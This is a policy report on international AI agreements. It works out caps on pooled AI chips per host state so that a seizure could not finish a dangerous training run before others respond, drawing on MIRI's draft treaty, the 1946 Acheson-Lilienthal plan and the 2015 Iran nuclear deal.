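# Limits on how many pooled AI chips one country or one site may hold, set so that no single seizure allows a dangerous training run

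## Pooled chips, seizure, and what a cap is meant to do

Several research groups have drafted international agreements to slow or halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Most of the drafts would control the specialised chips used to train these systems, and some would gather the chips into declared facilities open to foreign inspectors. The state where a facility is located could seize it. A chip cap limits the computing capacity that one country or one facility may hold. It is meant to ensure that a state that seized the chips within its reach could not finish training a dangerous AI system before other states stopped it.

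### Chips, FLOP and training runs

An AI chip is a processor specialised for multiplying large grids of numbers, with a big store of very fast memory attached. Training an AI model consists almost entirely of such multiplications. A large model contains hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, software repeatedly passes text and other data through the model, correcting the weights slightly each time. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations on non-integer numbers, that it takes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The paper is a draft treaty with commentary, from the nonprofit Machine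 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Chips differ in speed, so a treaty needs a common measure of capacity. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one NVIDIA H100, which performs about 990 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. An H100 runs about twice as fast in the less precise 8-bit format. These are peak speeds, which no real training run reaches because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The share of the peak that a run achieves is called its utilisation.

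Scher and colleagues would let nobody keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility, and part of their case for that number is a short sum. In 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s at 50% utilisation deliver

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

Under these assumptions, 16 undeclared chips would take about 7.3 days to complete a run of 10²² FLOP and two years to complete one of 10²⁴ FLOP. The MIRI draft requires inspectors to approve any run above the lower figure and prohibits runs from the higher figure upward. The assumptions favour someone cheating, since both times would double in 16-bit arithmetic.

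Developers buy chips by the thousand because using more of them together shortens a training run. If utilisation stayed at 50%, which is hard to achieve in a large cluster, 1,000 H100s would complete 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, 10,000 in 28 hours, and 100,000 in under three hours.

### Why an agreement would gather chips

A limit on training runs is of little use unless other states can check it, and chips are the easiest ingredient of an AI model to check. They are physical objects that somebody has to buy, house and power, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. This is the main reason *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, builds its verification schemes around hardware. However, current chips have weak built-in security, and inspectors cannot reliably tell from a distance what the chips are computing. Scher and colleagues conclude that, short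 of destroying the world's stock of chips, the only feasible option for now is to put them in declared facilities and give inspectors physical access. In late 2025 they expected chips that could dependably report their own use to take another two to five years to develop.

The number of facilities also affects how hard verification is. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend centralising chips early, partly because fewer countries and data centre operators would then have to take part in verification. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. It would also require states to consolidate further if there were too many sites to monitor.

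Here, "the pool" means all the AI chips in declared, monitored facilities under an agreement, and a "host" is a state with part of the pool on its territory. The chips need not all be in one place. Under the MIRI draft, large data centres could stay where they are and keep their private owners, while smaller clusters might have to move into bigger buildings.

Scher and colleagues' second reason for gathering chips is that other states can more easily watch and disable them. This is true for outside states with the means to act. But gathering chips also helps a host that wants to seize them, because it gives the host a working installation that it could not easily have assembled in secret. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of methods for enforcing AI agreements, reports that a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large water-cooled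 chillers. A state that smuggled in the same number of chips would still have to build the power supply and cooling and connect the machines, whereas a host that seized the site would get all of this, probably along with some of the staff.

A state that seizes a data centre avoids the time needed to build one and gives no notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore recommends that a state lawfully withdrawing from an agreement give four months' notice, since a state outside the agreement might build a data centre and catch up.

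Concern about where AI data centers are located has begun to reach mainstream policy debate. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) starts from the premise that choosing a site is now a strategic decision as well as a commercial one, and that governments need to decide which assets can go in which jurisdictions, and on what conditions. The parties to an agreement that pooled chips would have to decide this for every host at once.

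### Open seizure and secret cheating

Most writing on the enforcement of AI agreements concerns secret cheating, in which a state hides chips or disguises a forbidden training run as a permitted one, and the remedy is better detection. In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the United States and China put their chips into mutually audited data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a determined cheat using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That figure depends on many assumptions about secret research, but it is clear why a hidden project with so few chips would be slow.

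Seizure is a different kind of breach. A host or another armed actor takes control of pooled chips in violation of the agreement, with little effort to hide it. It locks out or arrests the inspectors and shuts off the cameras. Monitoring has then alerted every other party that something is wrong, but the chips keep running. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting covert violations "do not prevent overt violations". For overt violations, they rely on export controls, sanctions and, if these fail, action to disrupt the offender's AI development.

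A country that cheats secretly has a small stock of chips and, with luck, years to use them, while a host that seizes pooled chips may have hundreds of thousands but must expect interference from the first day. An agreement could therefore be very effective for finding hidden clusters and still fail to stop a host from openly seizing the chips it holds.

An operator's ability to shut down pooled chips is no safeguard after a seizure, because the seizer then controls the operator. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the reliable last resort inside a monitored facility, since gathering the chips lets the operator cut power to all of them from a single point, but this works only while the operator still answers to the agreement. Plan A's designers appear to have this problem in mind. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel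 Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, describes kill switches under the rival's control and new data centres in third countries, where an attack on the building would be less likely to start a war. Finke assumes, more pessimistically, that no party can halt another's AI development by itself, which leaves the damage to a violator's reputation as the main reason to comply.

### Breakout as a race

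Arms control specialists use the word breakout for a dash from a permitted position to a forbidden weapon. In the MIRI draft, it means an attempt by one party to create superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, before anyone else can stop it. Whoever seizes the chips must gain control of the machines, install their own software and data, and train the model. Meanwhile, governments must work out what has happened, agree on what to do, and act, whether by remote disablement, sabotage or a military strike. If the training run finishes first, stopping the chips may achieve little, because whoever seized them can copy the finished weights and carry them elsewhere.

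Whether a seizure allows a dangerous training run depends on four quantities. The danger threshold is the amount of training compute, in FLOP, at which experts judge that a run could produce a dangerous model with the methods available at the time. The response time is the time from the seizure until other states have stopped the seized chips from working. The start-up delay is the time from the seizure until the chips are training the seizer's model. This delay helps the defenders, because chips that are idle or still doing their old work add no compute to the seizer's run. The number of chips seized, together with their utilisation, determines how fast the run approaches the threshold once it starts.

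If other states need a week to respond, the seizer starts training at once, and the danger threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP, then under the assumptions of the 16-chip calculation, a host with 10,000 H100-equivalents would finish in 28 hours, well before the response. A host with 100 would need almost four months. A cap is meant to keep every host below the size, somewhere between these two, at which it could finish within the week. The week is only an illustration, and the threshold is at least as uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate the training limits in published proposals, and the strict prohibitions range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. With 100,000 H100s, reaching those limits would take from under three hours to almost four months.

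The number of chips is the only one of the four quantities that negotiators can write directly into a treaty and inspectors can count. The number in each building is on record from the day the agreement enters into force. Negotiators can also try to shorten the response time with kill switches and prior agreement on what to do, but they will not know how well these measures work until somebody tests them.

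Under a cap, a host could still seize its chips, but it would not have enough of them for a dangerous training run, which is meant to remove much of the motive for seizing them. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, and Scher and colleagues appeal to it when they argue that the prospect of a credible disabling action discourages breakout. The cap only protects against training. A seizer could still use the chips to run any model it already had, so the scheme assumes that no existing model is dangerous enough for that to be a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues accept the same condition for their own draft, and so want a halt before such a model exists.

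### The missing calculation

Published proposals do not include this calculation. Scher and colleagues come close when they consider the objection that breakout may be too quick if any AI chips still exist. They grant that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled its chips and chip factories, but they answer that strong verification backed by political will should be enough to stop a rogue state. This answer is optimistic about the response time but gives no figure for it. Their draft allows the governing council to limit the world's annual production of AI chips so that nobody stockpiles enough for a fast breakout, but the clause concerns total output, gives no number, and does not say how to divide the chips among hosts.

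The wider literature has the same gap. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only MIRI's gathers chips into monitored facilities, so the question of a host's share of a pool hardly comes up for the others. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis stops at detection, and they say they leave the response to a violation unspecified. Finke also sets aside the case where a state withdraws and the other parties consider the withdrawal illegitimate.

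*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to a worked model of this problem. It analyses a pause in AI development between two leading powers, and defines the response window as the time a secret programme would need to catch up with the paused leader, minus the time the leader would need to restart its own work. In the main example, with no delay in restarting, the window shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months two years later, because both countries keep adding chips while their AI models do not improve. Seizing a pool would start the same kind of race, and growing chip stocks would shorten the time to respond there too. But Gan's violator works in secret, the leader responds by resuming the race, and the model calculates how much monitoring would deter a violation, not how many chips a country may safely hold.

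This report calculates the caps in the following sections itself, using published estimates of each quantity involved. The caps assume that a single host seizes chips alone. Several hosts acting together could combine their chips, so they would need lower caps.

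## Two nuclear precedents: sharing out plants in 1946 and capping centrifuges in 2015

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear technology. In 1946 American planners proposed spreading internationally owned plants over several countries, so that a country that seized the plants on its soil would gain no lead over the others. Their plan contained no numbers. In 2015 negotiators set exact limits on Iran's uranium enrichment, so that Iran would need about a year to make the material for a bomb. Those limits applied to equipment Iran already owned, rather than shared equipment it might seize.

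### The Atomic Development Authority

In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its government was preparing a proposal for international control of the technology. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes how a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department took technical advice from a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The government released the resulting report in March 1946, and it became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Its main author was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

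The consultants doubted that inspection alone could work, because if countries ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to judge whether a lawful plant served an unlawful purpose. They therefore proposed a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, to own and run everything intrinsically dangerous: uranium mines and refineries, the plants that separate out explosive uranium, the reactors that produce plutonium, the stockpiles, and research on explosives. Countries could still run research reactors and, later, some power reactors, under licence and with "denatured" fuel, treated by the Authority to make it hard to use in a bomb. Any country that mined uranium for itself would break the agreement, whatever its reason.

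The Authority's plants would still have to be in some country's territory. In 1946 the main ones, at Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, were all in the United States, and the consultants conceded that other countries had little protection beyond America's peaceful intentions. They wanted the Authority's charter to include a plan for locating plants and stockpiles so as to keep a "strategic balance" among nations. The plan was meant to work even if the United Nations collapsed or one nation suddenly seized everything the Authority had within its borders. The consultants did not expect guards to prevent a seizure, since any United Nations force at a plant could be little more than a token. They relied on other nations having similar plants and materials on their own soil, so that a seizure need not put those nations at a disadvantage.

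They also counted on other nations having time to act, alone or together, after a seizure. The seizure would be obvious at once, and the consultants estimated that the seizing country would then need a year or more to produce enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war. To keep this interval long, they wanted stockpiles as small as economics and engineering allowed, and plants that were hard to convert to making bombs.

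Unlike a cap, a strategic balance protects countries by letting them match the seizer. That made sense when the fear was that one nation would have bombs and its rivals none. It works less well if the danger comes from the AI model itself, for instance because its developers cannot control it. A second country that rushed to train such a model on its own share would add to the danger. Equal shares can also be far too large. Ten hosts with 100,000 H100-equivalents each would be balanced, yet any of them could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP within hours.

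The consultants knew that their principle left open how to prevent stockpiles from becoming unduly large in one nation and small in another, and how to put reactors where people needed the power without upsetting the balance. They proposed first allocating plants among countries on the basis of security, then letting each country choose the site within its borders. They left it to whoever wrote the charter to decide how many plants and how much material one country might hold, and how to tell whether a distribution was balanced.

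### What became of the idea

Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented his country's proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), as his speech is known, still called for spreading dangerous activities throughout the world and keeping stockpiles in more than one place, but again gave no numbers. Baruch put far more weight on punishment. He listed the seizure of an Authority plant among the offences that should bring immediate and certain penalties, and he wanted no member of the Security Council to be able to veto them.

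Baruch argued for removing the veto on the grounds that there would be no time for a long debate. He warned that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret. The consultants' estimate of a year or more was for enough bombs to influence a war, whereas Baruch's was for the first bomb. Baruch also thought the public had overestimated denaturing as a safeguard. He was right to be sceptical, since Wu, writing 25 years later, notes that nobody had yet shown that it worked in practice.

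The Soviet Union made a counterproposal five days after Baruch's speech. Wu traces the deadlock that followed to three issues: the form of control, including ownership and inspection; the order in which countries would give up their advantages; and enforcement without a veto. The order was awkward because the United States would keep its own plants during the transition. The consultants had assured American readers that this would leave their country in a favourable position if the plan broke down. The Soviet Union was unwilling to give up its veto and abstained when the commission voted at the end of December 1946. According to the US Department of Energy's history of the period, the plan was a dead letter by early 1947. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had exploded its own bomb.

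The location of plants was not one of Wu's three issues, so the failure is weak evidence about whether countries could have agreed on shares. In the later United Nations debates, a delegate who opposed international ownership proposed national quotas for raw materials and atomic fuel, and complained that the question had received too little attention. The more general lesson is about enforcement. Baruch understood that a slow response would make the warning useless, but his proposed remedy required a rival great power to give up its veto.

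### How the Iran deal turned caps into a year

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while weapons-grade uranium contains about 90%. Iran raises the concentration with centrifuges, machines that spin uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed to separate uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. "Breakout time" is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

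Shortly before the negotiations Iran's breakout time was about two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association (2024). Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) reports that the American negotiators had instructions to raise it to one year and keep it there for a decade or more. The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), the agreement that Iran reached with six powers and the European Union, does not mention the year. It sets these limits:

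- For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with at most 5,060 centrifuges, all of its first-generation model, the IR-1, and all at one site, Natanz.
- For 15 years, it could keep another 1,044 IR-1s at a second site, Fordow, but could have no uranium there.
- For 15 years, it could not enrich uranium beyond 3.67%.
- For 15 years, its stockpile of enriched uranium had to stay below 300 kg, measured as uranium hexafluoride.

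Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gives the figures for a simple calculation. Enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 4,000 SWU, and an IR-1 at Natanz delivered about 0.79 SWU a year. The permitted centrifuges would therefore need

4,000 ÷ (5,060 × 0.79) ≈ 1 year.

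The same calculation gives a cap on centrifuges once a breakout time is chosen. For one year, the cap is 4,000 ÷ 0.79, or about 5,063. The deal's limit was 5,060, a closer match than such rounded inputs justify.

The calculation assumes that Iran starts from natural uranium. Most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning, when the isotope is scarcest. By the time uranium reaches 3.5%, about three quarters of the work for a bomb is done, and only about 955 SWU remain. The Wisconsin Project's estimates show how much a stock of low-enriched uranium would help:

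| IR-1 centrifuges in use | Starting from natural uranium | Starting from enough 3.5% uranium for a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 (in use in October 2015) | 6.8 months | 1.6 months |
| 6,104 (all that the deal let Iran install) | 10 months | 2.4 months |
| 5,060 (all that the deal let Iran enrich with) | 12 months | 2.9 months |

A cap on centrifuges alone would have left Iran less than three months from a bomb's worth of uranium. One bomb takes about 1,053 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.5%, and in November 2015 Iran had 8,306 kg, enough for seven. The 300 kg limit on this gas left Iran with at most 28% of what one bomb requires.

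Even the permitted 300 kg would save Iran some time. By this report's rough arithmetic, that stock represents about 870 SWU of work already done, so Iran would need only about 3,130 SWU more, which 5,060 centrifuges would deliver in a little over nine months. The estimate rises to the official one year if the bomb is assumed to need more uranium. The Wisconsin Project assumes 16 kg in the finished core. The Washington Institute, a think tank, uses the standard of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, which is about 27 kg and takes about 5,000 SWU. With that figure and the same stock, Iran would need about 12 months.

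The limit on enrichment level matters too, because 300 kg of uranium enriched to 20% or 60% would need little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Tightening one of the three limits can make up for loosening another. Defense One points out that negotiators could have allowed a larger stockpile in exchange for fewer centrifuges and kept the breakout time the same.

### Why the deal also restricted research

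A cap on the number of centrifuges restricts enrichment less if each centrifuge improves. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* estimates that Iran's newer IR-2m and IR-4 centrifuges each deliver 3 to 5 SWU a year, compared with about 1 for the IR-1. If Iran had been allowed to use those models for all 5,060 of its centrifuges, it could have enriched enough natural uranium for a bomb in about two to three months, assuming this takes 4,000 SWU.

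The deal therefore restricted research. For ten years Iran could test only four newer models with uranium, and only in ways that did not accumulate enriched material. It could run one group of up to ten IR-4 centrifuges. It had to wait eight and a half years before testing groups of up to 30 of its two most advanced models. Engineers could design new centrifuges on computers, but they needed approval from a commission of all the parties to build a prototype for mechanical testing.

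When Iran later broke these limits, its engineers learned to run more advanced centrifuges, and they would keep that knowledge even if Iran returned to the deal and removed the machines. Before 2015, American analysts had assumed that Iran would rely on its IR-1 centrifuges in a breakout, because it had little experience with anything better. In October 2021, Brewer wrote in *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* that Iran's work with the newer machines had undermined this assumption. Restoring the one-year breakout time might have required lower limits on centrifuges or uranium than in 2015, which Brewer expected Iran to refuse. A chip cap likewise becomes too loose when better training methods reduce the computing power that a dangerous model needs.

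Stored centrifuges were another weak point of the 2015 deal. Iran could keep its surplus machines at Natanz under IAEA monitoring, and the head of its nuclear agency said in 2016 that Iran could restore its former capacity within 45 days. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, found this plausible in *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks* (Foundation for Defense of Democracies). A chip cap would face the same problem with chips switched off or warehoused on the host's territory. These should count towards the cap unless the host would need longer to bring them into use than other states would need to respond.

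### Was breakout time the right measure?

Even some supporters of the deal criticized breakout time. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* lists several ways the measure can mislead. It covers only the time to produce material, and turning that material into a working weapon would take several more months. It counts one bomb, but a country would be unlikely to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for a single untested weapon. It also assumes that Iran would use its declared plants, whereas American intelligence thought secret ones more likely. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) makes the same point about secret plants, adding that the one-year estimate did not completely measure Iran's potential to produce weapons.

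Opponents of the deal complained instead that the one-year breakout time would not last. Heinonen argued that if Iran kept adding about 100 kg of low-enriched uranium a month, its breakout time would fall to half a year within a few months. He also cited a leaked Iranian plan to install advanced centrifuges after about ten years, and thought they would cut the time to a few weeks or less.

The deal's defenders replied that breakout time was never meant to measure everything. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that it helped quantify American goals and structure the negotiation of technical limits. The Arms Control Association adds that the aim was to make breakout unattractive, since it could not be made impossible, and that separate inspections were meant to catch secret work. The first two criticisms also favour the deal, because a country that wanted several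 working weapons would need more than the estimated time. The objection about secret plants is more serious, but it matters less for seizure. Seizure by definition involves declared equipment, so breakout time suits that case well.

Brewer sees "nothing magical" about the one-year target, arguing that with the deal's monitoring the United States could almost certainly detect a breakout and respond within months. In Brewer's view, the acceptable time depends on the quality of monitoring, the size of the programme and whether other countries would respond with diplomacy or force. The target was partly a political choice that helped sell the deal in the United States. If the target for a chip cap were chosen for political reasons, the cap could look strict but be too loose, so the target should be based on an estimate of how long a response would take.

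The United States left the deal in May 2018, and from July 2019 inspectors found that Iran was exceeding the limits. By October 2021, Iran's reported breakout time was a couple of months. The Congressional Research Service records an American estimate of as little as one week in March 2022, and one of "probably less than one week" in May 2025. The next month, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, and began further strikes in February 2026. The state of the programme is now unclear. The IAEA believes Iran still has about 441 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, but its inspectors still could not verify the stockpile in mid-November 2026, as International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) reports.

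Iran passed the limits openly and in steps over several years, rather than in a sudden dash for a bomb. Its breakout time shrank from a year to about a week, even though it produced no weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. A host could exceed a chip cap in the same way, by gradually installing extra chips while continuing to run them lawfully. The cap would then give no protection against a later seizure, so other states would have to treat the excess itself as a serious breach.

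### From uranium to computing power

The same basic calculation works for chips. FLOP replace separative work, chips replace centrifuges, and the danger threshold replaces the 4,000 SWU needed for a bomb. The largest safe number of machines is the work required divided by the work one machine can do in the time available. For chips, the time available is the working time, which is the response time minus the start-up delay.

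The uranium stockpile also has a counterpart in AI, because the weights of a partly trained model store past computation much as low-enriched uranium stores past separative work. Anyone who seized the chips and already had a model that further training could make dangerous would start partway to the threshold. Inspectors can weigh uranium and ship anything over the limit abroad, but they cannot limit copies of a file in the same way. A cap on chips therefore has to allow for whatever models that person or group could already obtain.

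A chip cap would lack some of the delays that helped in the nuclear case. After enriching its uranium, Iran would still have had to turn it into metal, shape a core and build a device around it. A trained model needs no comparable manufacturing step. Baruch presumed that no nation would start a war with only one bomb, but a host that had trained one dangerous model could run many copies of it on the chips it had seized. A chip cap must therefore prevent even the first dangerous training run, whereas the consultants of 1946 could count the time until a country had a useful number of bombs.

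The biggest difference is in how well anyone knows the amount required. Estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb span a factor of four. The Wisconsin Project's figure is 16 kg, which could fall to about 7 kg for a moderately skilled designer who accepted a smaller explosion, and the IAEA's is about 27 kg. These estimates rest on physics and on designs that engineers have understood for decades. The strict limits in published AI proposals span a factor of a thousand. Nobody has measured where the danger begins, and the amount of computation needed to reach it falls as training methods improve. The negotiators in 2015 could fix the number of Iran's centrifuges for ten years because a bomb would need about as much uranium at the end as at the beginning. A chip cap calculated from today's danger threshold could later prove too high.

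## How much training compute counts as dangerous

The training compute limits in laws and draft treaties are judgements. Lawmakers mostly use them to decide which developers to question, while treaty drafters use them to stop certain training runs. For a chip cap, the relevant figure is how much computing someone who seized the chips would still have to do, which may be far less than a full training run.

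### Limits in draft treaties and in law

The lowest threshold for a ban in the published proposals is 10²⁴ FLOP, in MIRI's draft treaty. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that MIRI would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but developers can test that only after training, when it may be too late to contain the model. The draft limits FLOP instead because developers can estimate a run's total before it starts and inspectors can check it by monitoring the chips.

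A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP is small by current standards and costs about a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two near-frontier models from 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP respectively. MIRI deliberately set the ban well below the frontier because it expected one or two years to pass before any treaty took effect, and by then better methods would let a run of that size produce a more capable model.

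The draft also has two lower limits. Monitoring starts at 10²² FLOP, which MIRI set high enough that hobbyists should not cross it by accident. The ban on further training of an existing model starts at 10²³ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues apply this limit to every model that predates the treaty. People could keep using those models, including ones trained with hundreds of times more compute than the treaty would allow for a new one. A technical body could revise all these numbers, and in an emergency its director-general could change them immediately for 30 days.

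| Training compute | Where the threshold appears | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | MIRI draft | Inspectors must approve and monitor the run |
| 10²³ FLOP | MIRI draft | Ban on further training of an existing model |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI draft | Ban on any training run |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Developer must assess and reduce systemic risks |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | Developer must publish safety information and report serious incidents |

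The European duties have applied since August 2025 and the Californian ones since January 2026. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for a federal reporting duty, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Neither law treats its threshold as the point where danger begins. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as a way to pick out models that deserve further scrutiny. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that the 10²⁶ line was supposed to rise over time so that it would cover only a few of the largest systems. A danger threshold, by contrast, falls as training methods improve. According to MIRI's *Summary*, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The legal thresholds are therefore little help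 in deciding how many chips a host may hold.

Experts do not agree on a better number. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, 2025) asked experts to respond to 98 statements. They generally agreed that regulators need several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but were divided on the role of training compute and on exactly how to set the values.

### The largest runs so far

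Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI computing, lists the training run for Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger runs have almost certainly taken place since, but developers rarely publish the figures. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A year of growth at that rate from Grok 4 gives 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Informal estimates based on the power supply of AI companies' data centres are lower, at a little over 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026.

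Developers have enough chips for much bigger runs. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. At 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, it could repeat all of Grok 4's training in about four days.

Developers have therefore trained models with far more than the 10²⁴ FLOP that MIRI would ban, and have probably reached 10²⁷ FLOP, the top of the published range. None of these runs has led to a catastrophe.

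### Is a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP too low?

One critic of the MIRI draft sees this record as a reason to loosen it. The critic was objecting to the draft's 16-chip limit for unmonitored clusters. At 50% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the time 16 H100s would need for a run of Grok 4's size is

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 6.25 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 1,980 years.

The critic argues that runs of that size have done no great harm, so the agreement should allow smaller ones. The critic would accept a limit that left an unmonitored cluster needing 50 years to match today's frontier, even with methods ten times as efficient, which works out to 64 chips instead of 16.

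The premise is sound, and MIRI shares it. When it set the thresholds, it did not consider the frontier models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense. But the premise alone does not support the conclusion, because a tenfold allowance for better methods is small for a rule meant to last 50 years. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year, and at that rate better methods would use up the allowance in about two years.

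The record also comes from companies that put safeguards on their models and had strong reasons to avoid a disaster. A host that had just seized a data centre might use the same model very differently. A history of harmless runs sets a lower bound on the danger threshold for the methods used, but we can't tell from it how far above that bound the threshold lies.

MIRI argues that it is hard to predict how much training compute would be dangerous. Small experiments let researchers forecast a large training run's loss (how badly the model predicts text it has not seen) fairly well. But MIRI says these forecasts are difficult to turn into a danger threshold, because nobody has a dependable way to translate loss into real abilities, such as doing AI research, and because the forecasts assume that methods and data stay the same, while both are improving quickly. MIRI compares the situation to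 driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

Later evidence supports MIRI's point about prediction. In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Larger runs and better methods could both have contributed. Either way, a forecast made at the end of 2025 by extending the old trend would have been badly wrong within months.

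More training compute also does not always produce a more capable model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the disappointed reception of GPT-4.5, a very large model OpenAI released in early 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller one from its competitor Anthropic.

Some people would prefer to define limits by loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the argument that loss is a better measure than compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this kind of loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and software rewards its successes. The choice matters less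 for a chip cap, because negotiators who set a limit on loss would still have to convert it into FLOP before they could count chips.

Unpredictability justifies a safety margin, but it would support a limit of 10²³ or 10²⁵ FLOP just as well as 10²⁴. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is 500 times below the largest known run, and if the compute needed falls threefold a year, better methods will use up that margin in less than six years. MIRI wants to restrict research for this reason, and it calls its thresholds a gamble. It is betting that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the methods that exist when the treaty begins, and that 10²² FLOP is too little even with methods that somebody develops illegally later.

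An overly strict threshold does less harm when it is used to set a chip cap than when it is used to ban lawful training. An overly strict ban deprives the world of useful models, while an overly strict cap only means that each host holds fewer chips and the agreement needs more hosts. But the critic's evidence counts for more with a cap, because a new model trained from scratch with 10²⁴ FLOP and present methods would be much weaker than models already on sale, and no host would seize a data centre to get one. So 10²⁴ FLOP is a sensible threshold for a cap only if a host that seizes the chips has something better to start from.

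### Starting from an existing model

The seizer would usually have access to an existing model. Much of the lawful work in a pool would be running such models, so their weights would probably be stored in the building. Encryption might keep the host from reading them, but the host could still download a published model. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best published model at cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best unpublished models of six to seven months earlier. Nobody has a full list of published models. For sizes well below the frontier, such as 10²³ FLOP, Epoch AI thinks the true number could easily be four times its projection.

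How much an existing model helps depends on what the seizer does with it. Continuing the original training saves only the compute already spent. If the danger threshold is 10²⁷ FLOP, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP saves 10% of the compute, and one trained with as much compute as Grok 4 saves half. The remaining compute is small only when the model is already close to the threshold. For example, a model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need another 10²⁵.

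Reinforcement learning may save far more compute. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had about the same loss after the first stage of training, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The scores appear to be on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where models without this kind of reasoning training have improved by 6 points a year. At that pace, o3's 22-point lead would take more than three and a half years.

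OpenAI has not published how much compute the extra training took, but DeepSeek's models give a rough idea. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. V3 took an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ including the training of V3. These figures are too rounded to give an exact difference, but the later training clearly used less compute than the original run.

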